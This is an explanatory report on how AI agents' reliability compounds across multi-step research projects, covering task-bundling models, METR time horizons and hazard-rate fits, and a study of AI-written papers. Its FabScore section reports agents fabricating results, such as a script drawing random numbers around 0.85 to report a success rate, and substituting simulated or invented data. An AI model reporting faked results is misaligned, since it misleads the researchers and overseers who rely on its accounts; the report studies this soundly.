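| 0.99 | AI does both with one check | 4.5 |

The switch to a single block happens at an α of about 0.92. The two plans take equally long at that point, so the number of hours doesn't jump, but the benefit of further improvement does. Raising α by 0.01 saves about three minutes just below the threshold and about an hour and a quarter just above it.

Human time in the block is proportional to 1/α¹² because the difficulties add up to 12. Reliability now has a multiplying effect, as in Kremer's model. Before the switch, a better AI only reduced the number of attempts at one easy step. Firms therefore raise the exponent on reliability when they respond to better AI by checking less often. A laboratory that checks every step and finds that a better agent barely helps could be close to a threshold where the next improvement would help a great deal.

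Demirer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why electricity and computers brought only modest gains until firms reorganised around them. In the example, however, even a perfect AI leaves the four-hour check, so it can reduce the human time the project needs by a factor of 3.5 at most.

### Evidence from how people use AI

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which ones people used it for, and the order of the steps. They took tasks from O\*NET, a US database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human raters had judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes, and Anthropic had matched millions of conversations with its Claude models to the same tasks.

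O\*NET doesn't record the order in which people do the tasks, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, for the most reasonable order in each occupation. They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had listed 13,482 steps in order. That catalogue has no data on AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task.

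| Prediction | Occupations, ordered by GPT-5-mini | Business processes, ordered by practitioners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps done with AI form runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in shuffled data | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in shuffled data |
| AI use is more likely next to other AI use | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely for each adjacent AI step, after controls | Too few comparable steps to test |
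| Scattering the steps AI could do lowers its use | No detectable effect | Use falls by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of scattering |

The third prediction is the most specific to the model, and the evidence for it has narrowed. In the abstract of an earlier version, Demirer and colleagues reported that scattering lowers AI use at the level of whole jobs. In the October 2026 version, only the business processes show a clear effect. The researchers argue that the effect should appear there because people recorded the order of those steps. But the AI labels are much worse for the business processes. After the matching, only 4% of their steps count as done with AI, compared with 13% in the occupations.

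Relying on GPT-5-mini to order the tasks creates another problem. If it tends to put similar tasks next to each other, and people use AI for similar tasks, runs of AI use would appear even if nobody had combined any steps. The conclusions held up under ten alternative prompts, and the method largely recovered the known order of steps in other data. The researchers also compared tasks of the same type across occupations, which produced the figure of 4 to 6 points. These checks make it less likely that the model's ordering explains the whole result, but they can't rule it out.

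The data also don't show whether anyone checked the work between steps. Two neighbouring tasks done with Claude count as a run even if a person read both outputs carefully. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, which means that at least 55% of the runs in the occupations were a single task, and any long unchecked blocks were rare.

### What workers do with the time they save

In Demirer and colleagues' model, saving time only lowers cost. Gans and Goldfarb assume instead that the worker spends the saved time on the remaining tasks and does them better, which they call the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses.

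The blog post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the model. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. Output is the product of all the qualities. A firm can rent a machine that does any one task at a fixed quality θ. If machines take over k of the tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the other n − k, and output changes from

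(a · h/n)ⁿ to θ^k · (a · h/(n − k))^(n−k)

Suppose a worker spends four hours on each of three tasks, with a quality of 1 on each. A machine has a quality of 2 and costs 5 units of output to rent.

| Tasks automated | Quality of each remaining task | Output | Output after rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | None left | 8 | −7 |

Automating one task loses money, but automating two is better than automating none, so Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles. If θ rises gradually while the rent stays at 5, the firm automates nothing until θ reaches about 1.9, and then automates two tasks at once. The worker keeps the third until θ reaches about 3.4, because someone who can spend all twelve hours on one task does it well. The tasks in a bundle don't have to be adjacent, unlike the steps in a block.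 Automating one task affects the return to automating another because the qualities of all the tasks multiply together and each automated task frees time for the rest.

The focus mechanism is probably weaker in research than this formula suggests. Quality in the model is proportional to time and has no upper limit, whereas the reliability of a research step can't exceed 100%. Suppose a scientist spends eight hours on each of ten steps and gets each right 95% of the time. An agent then takes over five steps, and she uses the freed time to double her hours on each of the other five, which halves her error rate. For the project to be at least as likely to be sound as before, the agent must get each of its steps right at least 92.6% of the time. Under Gans and Goldfarb's formula, it would need to be only half as good as she was, or 47.5%.

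The model also assumes that machines need no supervision. If the scientist spends all forty hours the agent frees up on checking its work, she has none of them left for her own steps.

Both models imply that average exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could help with, is a poor guide to how AI will affect the job. Gans and Goldfarb argue that exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. The blog post compares a management consultant, who has many exposed tasks but is still needed for the rest, with a truck driver, who could lose the job if AI took over driving. It also points out that a firm gains most from automating the last human task in a job, because it needs the worker until then.

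Two research projects can both have an exposure of 80%, meaning AI can do eight of their ten steps, but need different numbers of checks. If the other two steps are at the ends, a single check might cover all eight. If they are in the middle, they can split the eight into three blocks that each need a check.

### Which steps a scientist should keep

A five-step version of the hospital project shows how the best division of work changes as agents improve. The hours and difficulties below are invented, but they reflect a common view that AI is better at carrying out a study than at deciding what to study or what the results mean.

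| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | Difficulty, d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | 6 hours | 4 hours | 10 |
| Data | 16 hours | 6 hours | 2 |
| Code and runs | 24 hours | 5 hours | 2 |
| Statistics | 6 hours | 3 hours | 2 |
| Interpretation | 8 hours | 5 hours | 12 |

Doing everything by hand takes 60 hours. Comparing all the possible arrangements under Demirer and colleagues' assumptions gives these cheapest plans.

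| AI quality, α | What the scientist does | Human hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | Chooses the question, checks the statistics, interprets the results | 19.6 |
| 0.95 | Checks the statistics, interprets the results | 14.8 |
| 0.99 | Checks the interpretation | 6.6 |

The first plan fits the distinction between implementation and judgment in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025). In the paper's model, tools that extend people's mental abilities replace skill at implementation but may make judgment more valuable.

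The second plan is much less sensible. At an α of 0.95, the agent chooses the right question only 60% of the time. The model still assigns that step to the agent, on the assumption that the scientist will notice a wrong question when she checks the statistics three steps later. But she may not notice, because the statistics can be flawless even when the question is wrong.

Suppose her check catches every error except a wrong question. The plan then appears to take only 12.1 hours per project, because she no longer rejects attempts with a wrong question, but 40% of the results are false, so each sound result takes 20.2 hours. If she spends six hours choosing the question herself, each sound result takes 18.1 hours and none are false. She should therefore do the steps whose errors she couldn't see later, even when delegating a block that includes them appears to take less time.

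This changes only when the agent becomes reliable at those steps. At an α of 0.99, it chooses the right question 90% of the time. Her six hours now prevent about one false result in ten, which is worthwhile if the difference between a sound result and a false one is worth more than about 63 hours of her time. That is almost certainly true of a study that will change how a hospital treats patients, but it might not be true of a routine comparison of two methods.

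This analysis overstates the scientist's reliability because the model assumes that manual steps never fail. The student, for example, left the duplicate records in her data.

The remaining human work also has to be divided among people. When the firm can redesign its jobs in Demirer and colleagues' model, wages depend on the total skill a job requires, so narrow jobs are cheaper, but every hand-off between workers takes time. In one example with three tasks, three specialists would cost 9 units if hand-offs were free. Hand-offs raise the cost to 18.5, so giving the first two tasks to one person is slightly cheaper, at 18. AI could favour broader jobs by reducing the skill they require, or narrower jobs by summarising the work so far to make hand-offs easier. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can change the boundaries of jobs without automating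 any task, by reducing the context that people lose in a hand-off.

In Demirer and colleagues' version of the model, automated steps require no human skill. This assumption is risky for research, because a scientist who has never cleaned hospital records is unlikely to suspect that duplicate records explain a surprisingly good score.

### When checks miss errors and retries aren't free

In the three-step example, where a block took 15.6 hours instead of 35.4, about three-quarters of the attempts at the block fail, so the quality of the results depends heavily on the final check. Suppose the person accepts 95% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, like the fallible checker in the earlier examples. Only 62% of the accepted results from the block are then sound, compared with 98% when the person does the first two steps by hand. To match that, the person would have to accept fewer than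 one in a hundred wrong attempts from the block. This is especially hard when checking a finished paper, because an early error may leave no trace in the text.

A more thorough check takes longer, and the person has to repeat it for every attempt. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking a longer block could take more time, but they leave this out of the model for simplicity. They also treat running the AI as free, as it would be under a fixed subscription. In the example, the block remains the better option as long as each attempt uses less than about nine hours of human time, with any computing converted to its value in hours. Inspecting all three steps would exceed that limit, at 32.5 hours per attempt, and a failed training run that used a week of a laboratory's chips could easily exceed it too.

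The formula assumes that the AI's errors at different steps are independent. If they cluster in the same attempts, the block does slightly better than the formula gives, with the time falling from 15.6 hours to 13.3 at best.

But if the AI tends to repeat its mistakes, retrying can take longer than doing the work by hand. Suppose its success rate of 0.30 on the second step is an average of 0.55 on half the projects and 0.05 on the other half. Retrying until the block succeeds then takes 51 hours on average, which is longer than doing the first two steps by hand. If the person instead switches to doing those steps by hand after three failures, the average falls to about 27.5 hours. Most of the original time saving is lost, but trying the block first is still faster than starting by hand.

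Automatic checks can recover much of this saving where they exist. If a program could recognise every failure at the second step, the agent could retry that step until it passed. In the original example, the human time would fall from 15.6 hours to 4.7, and the person would no longer have to find that step's errors in the final output. Software can't recognise a badly chosen question, so the scientist's hours are better spent on the question.

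## How success falls as tasks get longer

If errors are independent and every step is equally reliable, doubling the length of a project squares its chance of success. An agent that completes 70% of ten-step projects should complete 49% of twenty-step ones. Nobody has counted the steps in a large set of research projects, but METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has timed people on a few hundred software tasks and run AI agents on the same tasks. Its data allow a rough test of the product rule, with human working time in place of the number of steps.

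### METR's time horizon

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes its length. An agent then makes six separate attempts at the task, and a program scores them. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

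ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, a reflects the agent's ability, and b sets how quickly the odds of success fall each time the length doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

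METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average b of roughly 0.6. At that value, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%, and an agent's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. With the average slope, 12 hours at 50% corresponds to about 2.4 hours at 80%. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models now complete most of METR's tasks, so few hard ones remain to tell them apart. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more. When METR added an early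 version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute that the task would take a human. This chance is the *hazard rate*, the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next stretch of the task.

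Call the hazard rate λ per hour and divide a task of t hours into n equal pieces. The agent gets through each piece with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, and through all of them with a probability of (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches

success = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where h = (ln 2)/λ is the agent's half-life. Success halves with each added half-life, as the amount of a radioactive element does. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours completes 50% of 12-hour tasks, 25% of 24-hour tasks and 12.5% of 36-hour tasks.

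This is Kremer's product in continuous time. A step that takes m hours has a reliability of q = e^(−λm), and n such steps all succeed with probability e^(−λmn), which is qⁿ. With a half-life of 12 hours, a one-hour step has a reliability of 0.944. The probability that twenty such steps all succeed is 0.944²⁰, or about 32%, the same as the half-life formula gives for a 20-hour task. The continuous version also doesn't require deciding what counts as a step. As Ord notes, a 60-minute task has the same chance of success whether one divides it into six ten-minute pieces or into one twenty-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces. Like the basic O-ring equation, the continuous version assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them.

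The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or ten minutes for an agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon does.

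The constant-hazard model fitted people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model implies a success rate of about 0.4% at that length, but the measured rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that METR had pooled people of different abilities, and the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

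### Hamilton's falling hazard

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale, s, stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape, κ, determines how the hazard changes with time. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out, and if κ is below 1, it falls.

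Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a larger s but no consistent change in κ. Ord then abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), he writes that he was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. He summarises κ for the agents as about 0.6.

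The table compares four curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 24 hours | Success at 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 10 minutes | 3.9 hours | 25% | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 (agents) | 37 seconds | 1.8 hours | 35% | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 (people) | Under a second | 34 minutes | 41% | 31% |
| METR's curve, b = 0.6 | 3.6 minutes | 2.4 hours | 35% | 23% |

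For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard (a low κ) raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, so it is neither good nor bad overall. The Weibull curve for agents and METR's curve are almost the same from a few hours to two days, so we can't tell from the data which is more accurate. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models.

Yet the two curves imply very different horizons at high reliability. Their 99% horizons differ sixfold in the table, and Ord reports a twentyfold difference from Hamilton's fits. The gap is very sensitive to the shape parameter, and a κ of 0.5 would widen it in the table to about 24-fold. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he considers it more plausible a priori, but he mainly concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more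 tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

This uncertainty is a problem for research because a twenty-step project needs a reliability of 0.99 at every step to succeed 82% of the time. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the longest step it can do that reliably would take a person between about half a minute and ten minutes, depending on the curve.

The shape also affects what growth in time horizons implies about error rates. If the hazard is constant, reducing it by some factor lengthens every horizon by the same factor. In the online version of his 2025 paper, Ord argued that this holds for any curve as long as the hazard falls by the same factor at all times, but it holds only when the hazard is constant. With a κ of 0.6, halving the hazard at every moment multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, and a 34% fall is enough to double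 them. If Hamilton's curve is right, error rates have therefore fallen considerably more slowly than time horizons have grown.

### Do agents settle in, or do the hard tasks fail early?

One explanation for a falling hazard is that agents become familiar with the task as they work. An agent ten hours into the hospital project has found the files, understood the columns and got its code running, so it may be less likely to go wrong in the eleventh hour than it was in the first. It may also have learned to notice and repair its mistakes.

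The other explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a laboratory's projects are easy for its agent, with a reliability of 0.99 at every step, and half are hard, with a reliability of 0.81, so the average is 0.90. The table compares this mix with a set of projects that all have a per-step reliability of 0.90.

| Number of steps | All projects at 0.90 | Half at 0.99, half at 0.81 |
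| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 65% |
| 10 | 35% | 51% |
| 20 | 12% | 42% |

In the mix of easy and hard projects, 10% fail at the first step. By the eleventh step, most of the hard projects have already failed and 88% of the survivors are easy, so only about 3% of survivors fail at that step. The group's hazard falls by two-thirds even though the agent gets no better at any project as it works.

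METR's curves cannot distinguish between these explanations, because METR doesn't record when an attempt first goes wrong. The estimated hazard in the eleventh hour comes from comparing ten-hour tasks with different tasks that take eleven hours. Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that averaging over tasks of different difficulty would make a constant hazard look like a falling one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the argument precise and traces it to 1970s work in demography on populations in which the frail die first.

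Repeated attempts at the same task show large differences between tasks. METR tested GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had a 50% chance of success, an agent making six attempts at each task would have succeeded every time on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Differences in difficulty therefore explain at least part of the falling hazard. Agents may also become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but showing that would require following many attempts at one task and recording the step at which each first failed.

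Agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. An agent that completes 60% of tasks might always succeed at the same 60 in a hundred, or it might have a 60% chance of completing each one. In the first case, a laboratory can learn which tasks to delegate. In the second, the laboratory can't rely on the agent for any task, although retrying would help if the laboratory could recognise a good result. Researchers at Princeton University have found that agents' reliability improves more slowly than their accuracy.

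Agents also perform unevenly on work inside AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some results from OpenAI's tests of its agents on the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such internal figures with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which he based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the start of September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about real work.

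His comparison may reflect the 80% threshold as much as METR's chart. If OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, a constant hazard would put their 80% horizon between 40 and 80 minutes, not at 12. A mix of tasks could explain the difference. For example, 15% of the tasks might be impossible for the agent at any length, perhaps because it lacks access to something it needs. It would then have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would drop from a third of its 50% horizon to a ninth. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

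The multiplier on reliability is also smaller when projects differ in difficulty. In the earlier ten-step example, where every project had a reliability of 0.90 per step, halving the error rate produced 72% more sound results. In the mixed set, halving it raises reliability per step to 0.995 for the easy projects and 0.905 for the hard ones. The share of sound projects rises from 51% to 66%, which is only 29% more sound results, because the easy projects had little room to improve and most of the hard ones still fail. A laboratory that knows only its agent's average reliability per step would expect far too large an improvement from the new model.

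### Splitting a long task among fresh agents

A falling hazard may be a reason to keep one agent on a task from start to finish. With a κ of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a single agent completes 35% of 24-hour tasks. Under the same formula, if two agents split the task and worked 12 hours each, both would succeed 25% of the time, and four agents working six hours each would all succeed 16% of the time. The rates fall because each new agent would have to go through the error-prone early hours again.

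The argument works only if agents settle in. If the hazard falls because tasks differ in difficulty, a fresh agent faces the same easy or hard project as the first. In the mixed set of ten-step projects, an agent gets through five steps 95% of the time on easy projects and 35% of the time on hard ones. Two agents doing five steps each therefore complete 90% of the easy projects and 12% of the hard ones, which averages 51%, the same as a single agent doing all ten steps. Squaring the average five-step success rate of 65% gives 42%, which wrongly implies that splitting the project lowers the success rate.

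Handovers can still lose information, and a fresh agent may misread the notes it receives. METR's curves contain no evidence about either problem. Experiments that follow one model through a single long task provide some evidence that a fresh start can help.

### When one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total over many steps. Because the plan was fixed and each step was easy, any decline in accuracy had to come from carrying out the steps. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and errors in the record of earlier steps made further errors more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Larger models also showed self-conditioning, but it disappeared when models reasoned at length before each answer.

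Asking the model to verify its own work did not fully fix the problem and used up more of its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Taking a majority vote over several answers barely helped. Deleting all but the most recent steps from the context worked much better, since the model then saw fewer of its own mistakes. This was possible because each new total depended only on the previous one. A research agent would still need some information from earlier steps, such as the definition of a readmission, and could not safely delete it.

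*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* had the same family of models keep a written count of their progress. Inserting extra blocks of text disrupted the count far more than it disrupted the processing of each item. The equivalent in a research project might be an agent that still writes correct code but loses track of which experiments it has run.

These results seem to contradict Hamilton's, in which the hazard falls with time rather than rises. Both can be right if METR's tasks differ enough in difficulty. The success rate can then fall slowly across the whole set even though the agent becomes more error-prone within each task.

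Self-conditioning matters less when a single error spoils the project. Suppose a model's reliability is 0.98 until its first mistake and 0.80 afterwards. Its average accuracy over twenty steps is about 0.95, which would give an end-to-end success rate of 36% under the product rule. The true rate is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, because further errors can't change the outcome of a project that has already failed. The right q for the product rule is the reliability of a step when all the earlier steps are correct. An average over all the steps in a run underestimates q.

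The effect does more damage when a laboratory checks the work and repairs it. In the earlier examples of checking, a retry was as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but a model that still has its failed attempt in the context may do worse. If a retry's chance of success falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the average number of attempts per step rises only from 1.11 to 1.125, but if it falls to 0.30, the average rises to 1.33. A laboratory can avoid most of this by removing the failed attempt from the context or by giving the corrected files to a fresh agent.

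### How well human time stands in for the number of steps

Ord's model measures a task's length in hours of human work, while Kremer's uses the number of steps. The two measures are interchangeable only if each hour contains about the same number of chances for an agent to fail. METR's definition of a task helps a little because it requires a long task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily divide up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, much like a chain in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

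In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise that way for most task lengths, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A constant hazard cannot produce this pattern, because an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks would then complete only 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of 30-minute ones.

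The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that shifts all horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. The trend is therefore much better evidence than any single horizon, although it may be biased if stronger people did the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

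In its comparison across domains, METR excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if human time predicted success too weakly for a time horizon to be meaningful. This selects for domains where longer tasks are harder for AI, so the remaining domains can't show how common that pattern is.

Human time is probably least reliable as a guide to an agent's risk of failure on steps that depend on judgment. In the five-step version of the hospital project, choosing the question takes a person 6 hours and the code and runs take 24. A constant hazard per hour would make choosing the question about a quarter as risky for an agent as the code and runs, but the difficulties invented for that example made it five times as risky. METR's November update gives some support for this concern. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),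 METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

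## Fabrications, bugs and poor judgment in complete automated research projects

Unlike METR's tasks, which a program scores, a research project usually ends with a paper that no program can fully score. Several groups have therefore examined complete AI-run projects by rerunning the code, reading the logs or asking experts to review the result. Their samples are small, and some of the models they tested are more than two years old.

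### Fabricated results in 144 papers

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe a system that looks for fabrications in AI-written papers. They call a result a *fabrication* if it doesn't match what the code did, whether or not the agent meant to mislead.

FabScore gives a paper and its code to a coding agent, Claude Code, which treats every numerical result and figure label in the paper as a separate claim. The agent compares each claim with the code and any saved logs, and runs the code if reading it isn't enough. Each claim then gets one of six verdicts: verified, fabricated data, fabricated experimental procedure, fabricated reported value, unverifiable because the code is missing, or unverifiable because the evidence is too thin. If a claim has several faults, FabScore records the one that came earliest in the experiment.

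The researchers applied FabScore to 6,978 claims in 144 papers. It verified 50.0% of the claims, left 28.8% unresolved and classified 21.2% as fabricated. An AI model then sorted the fabrications by cause. These are the five largest groups.

| Cause | Share of all fabrications |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed or simulated values stand in for part of the experiment | 35% |
| The code computes a formula or metric incorrectly | 19% |
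| The code runs different steps, or in a different order, from those in the paper | 15% |
| The reported number contradicts the saved logs | 12% |
| Invented data replace the real data set | 4% |

One conference submission defined the success rate as the share of runs that reached the goal, but its evaluation script drew random numbers around a fixed value of 0.85. The paper reported a success rate of 85.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents take such shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement.

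To test the system, six AI researchers examined the 144 fabrications it had flagged in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of them, a precision of 98.6%. Precision doesn't measure how many fabrications the system missed, but the same test gives a hint. When Codex examined the 30 papers in place of Claude Code, it raised more false alarms, but the researchers confirmed 270 of its findings. Unless the two coding agents divided the papers into claims very differently, Claude Code missed at least 128 fabrications, or nearly half. The overall rate of 21.2% is therefore probably too low.

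AI reviewers did much worse. They had already assessed 54 papers in the sample, all submitted to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. The reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabrications that FabScore found in these papers, and only 10.2% of those in the experimental procedure. They caught most of these through contradictions within the text, but a paper can be consistent even when a script draws its results at random.

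The other papers came from three automated systems. The AI Scientist produced its papers with 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and MLR-Agent used 2025 models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. FARS, a 2026 system whose underlying models are not public, had by far the fewest fabrications, so the average for all 144 papers is a poor guide to what current agents do.

### Why half the papers are clean

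The papers contain about 48 claims each. If every claim had an independent 21.2% chance of being fabricated, the share of papers without a single fabrication would be

0.788⁴⁸ ≈ 0.00001

or one in 100,000. In fact FabScore found no fabrication in 75 of the 144 papers, or 52%. The fabrications must therefore cluster in the other 69 papers, which have an average of 21 each.

Some of this clustering could come from mixing good systems with bad ones, so the calculation is worth repeating for each source. The fourth column of the table gives the share of papers that would contain a fabrication if claims were independent.

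| Source | Claims per paper | Fabricated claims | Affected papers if independent | Affected papers in fact | Fabrications per affected paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist | 42 | 13.9% | 99.8% | 43% | 14 |
| MLR-Agent | 18 | 50.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% | 18 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 90 | 11.7% | Over 99.9% | 59% | 18 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 51 | 53.6% | Over 99.9% | 81% | 34 |
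| FARS | 45 | 0.4% | 17% | 10% | 2 |

Fabrications cluster strongly in certain papers within every source except FARS, which had only five or six fabricated claims across its thirty papers. The clustering is most extreme in MLR-Agent, where half of the papers have no fabrications and the other half average 18 each, as many as the total number of claims in a typical MLR-Agent paper.

FabScore's misses are unlikely to explain the pattern. If fabrications were independent, FabScore would have to have missed every one in 75 papers while finding an average of 21 in each of the others.

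The accepted conference papers appear to contain far fewer fabricated claims than the rejected ones, mainly because FabScore could verify or refute so few of their claims. It left 68.5% of the claims in accepted papers unresolved, compared with 16.5% in rejected papers. Among the claims it did resolve, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones.

Fabrications cluster partly because one mistake can produce many false claims. If an agent invents a data set, every number it computes from that data set is a fabrication. Failures also concentrate in the harder projects, as they do in METR's harder tasks.

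This clustering is consistent with Kremer's product rule, which applies to steps rather than claims. If projects have ten steps, each with a reliability of 0.937 and independent errors, about 52% of them will have no errors, as in Chen and colleagues' sample. If each error spoils all the numbers after it, the affected papers will contain many false claims and the rest will contain none. Treating the claims as a chain of 48 steps, each with a reliability of 0.788, would greatly exaggerate both the number of spoiled papers and the gain from a better agent.

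The size of the gain depends on what the better agent fixes. If each affected paper had one mistake that caused its fabrications, and the agent avoided half of these mistakes, the share of clean papers would rise from 52% to 76%. If the agent instead got half of the fabricated numbers right in every affected paper, the share of false claims would fall as much as in the first case, but a typical affected paper would still contain about ten fabrications. A laboratory that tracked only the share of false claims could not distinguish the two improvements.

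Clustering makes affected papers easier to find. Suppose 21 of a paper's 48 claims are fabricated, and someone picks five claims at random and reruns the code behind them. The chance of finding at least one fabrication is 95%. If only one claim were fabricated, the chance would be 10%.

### When a false number spoils the conclusion

One fabrication doesn't necessarily make a paper worthless. In the hospital project, the student could report a false training time and still be right that logistic regression predicts better, but a false accuracy score for the random forest would invalidate her conclusion. FabScore doesn't record which claims a paper's conclusion depends on, so its paper-level rates include both kinds of fabrication.

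Suppose a paper's conclusion depends on five of its 48 claims and the fabrications are randomly distributed among the claims. One fabrication then has a 10% chance of affecting at least one of those five claims, two have a 20% chance, and 21 have a 95% chance. By this rough estimate, most of the affected papers in the sample have unsupported conclusions, but most of the affected FARS papers might not.

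The real risk is probably higher, because the fabrications are unlikely to be random. If agents fake the parts they can't build, they are likely to fake the new method, and the conclusion usually depends on that method. One FARS paper reported a difference of about ten percentage points, but the saved results gave 2.2. Whether that ruins the paper depends on whether the difference was the main finding or a side comparison.

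A dispute in materials science shows how one shared step can put a whole set of results in doubt. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, in *Nature*. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. The paper originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

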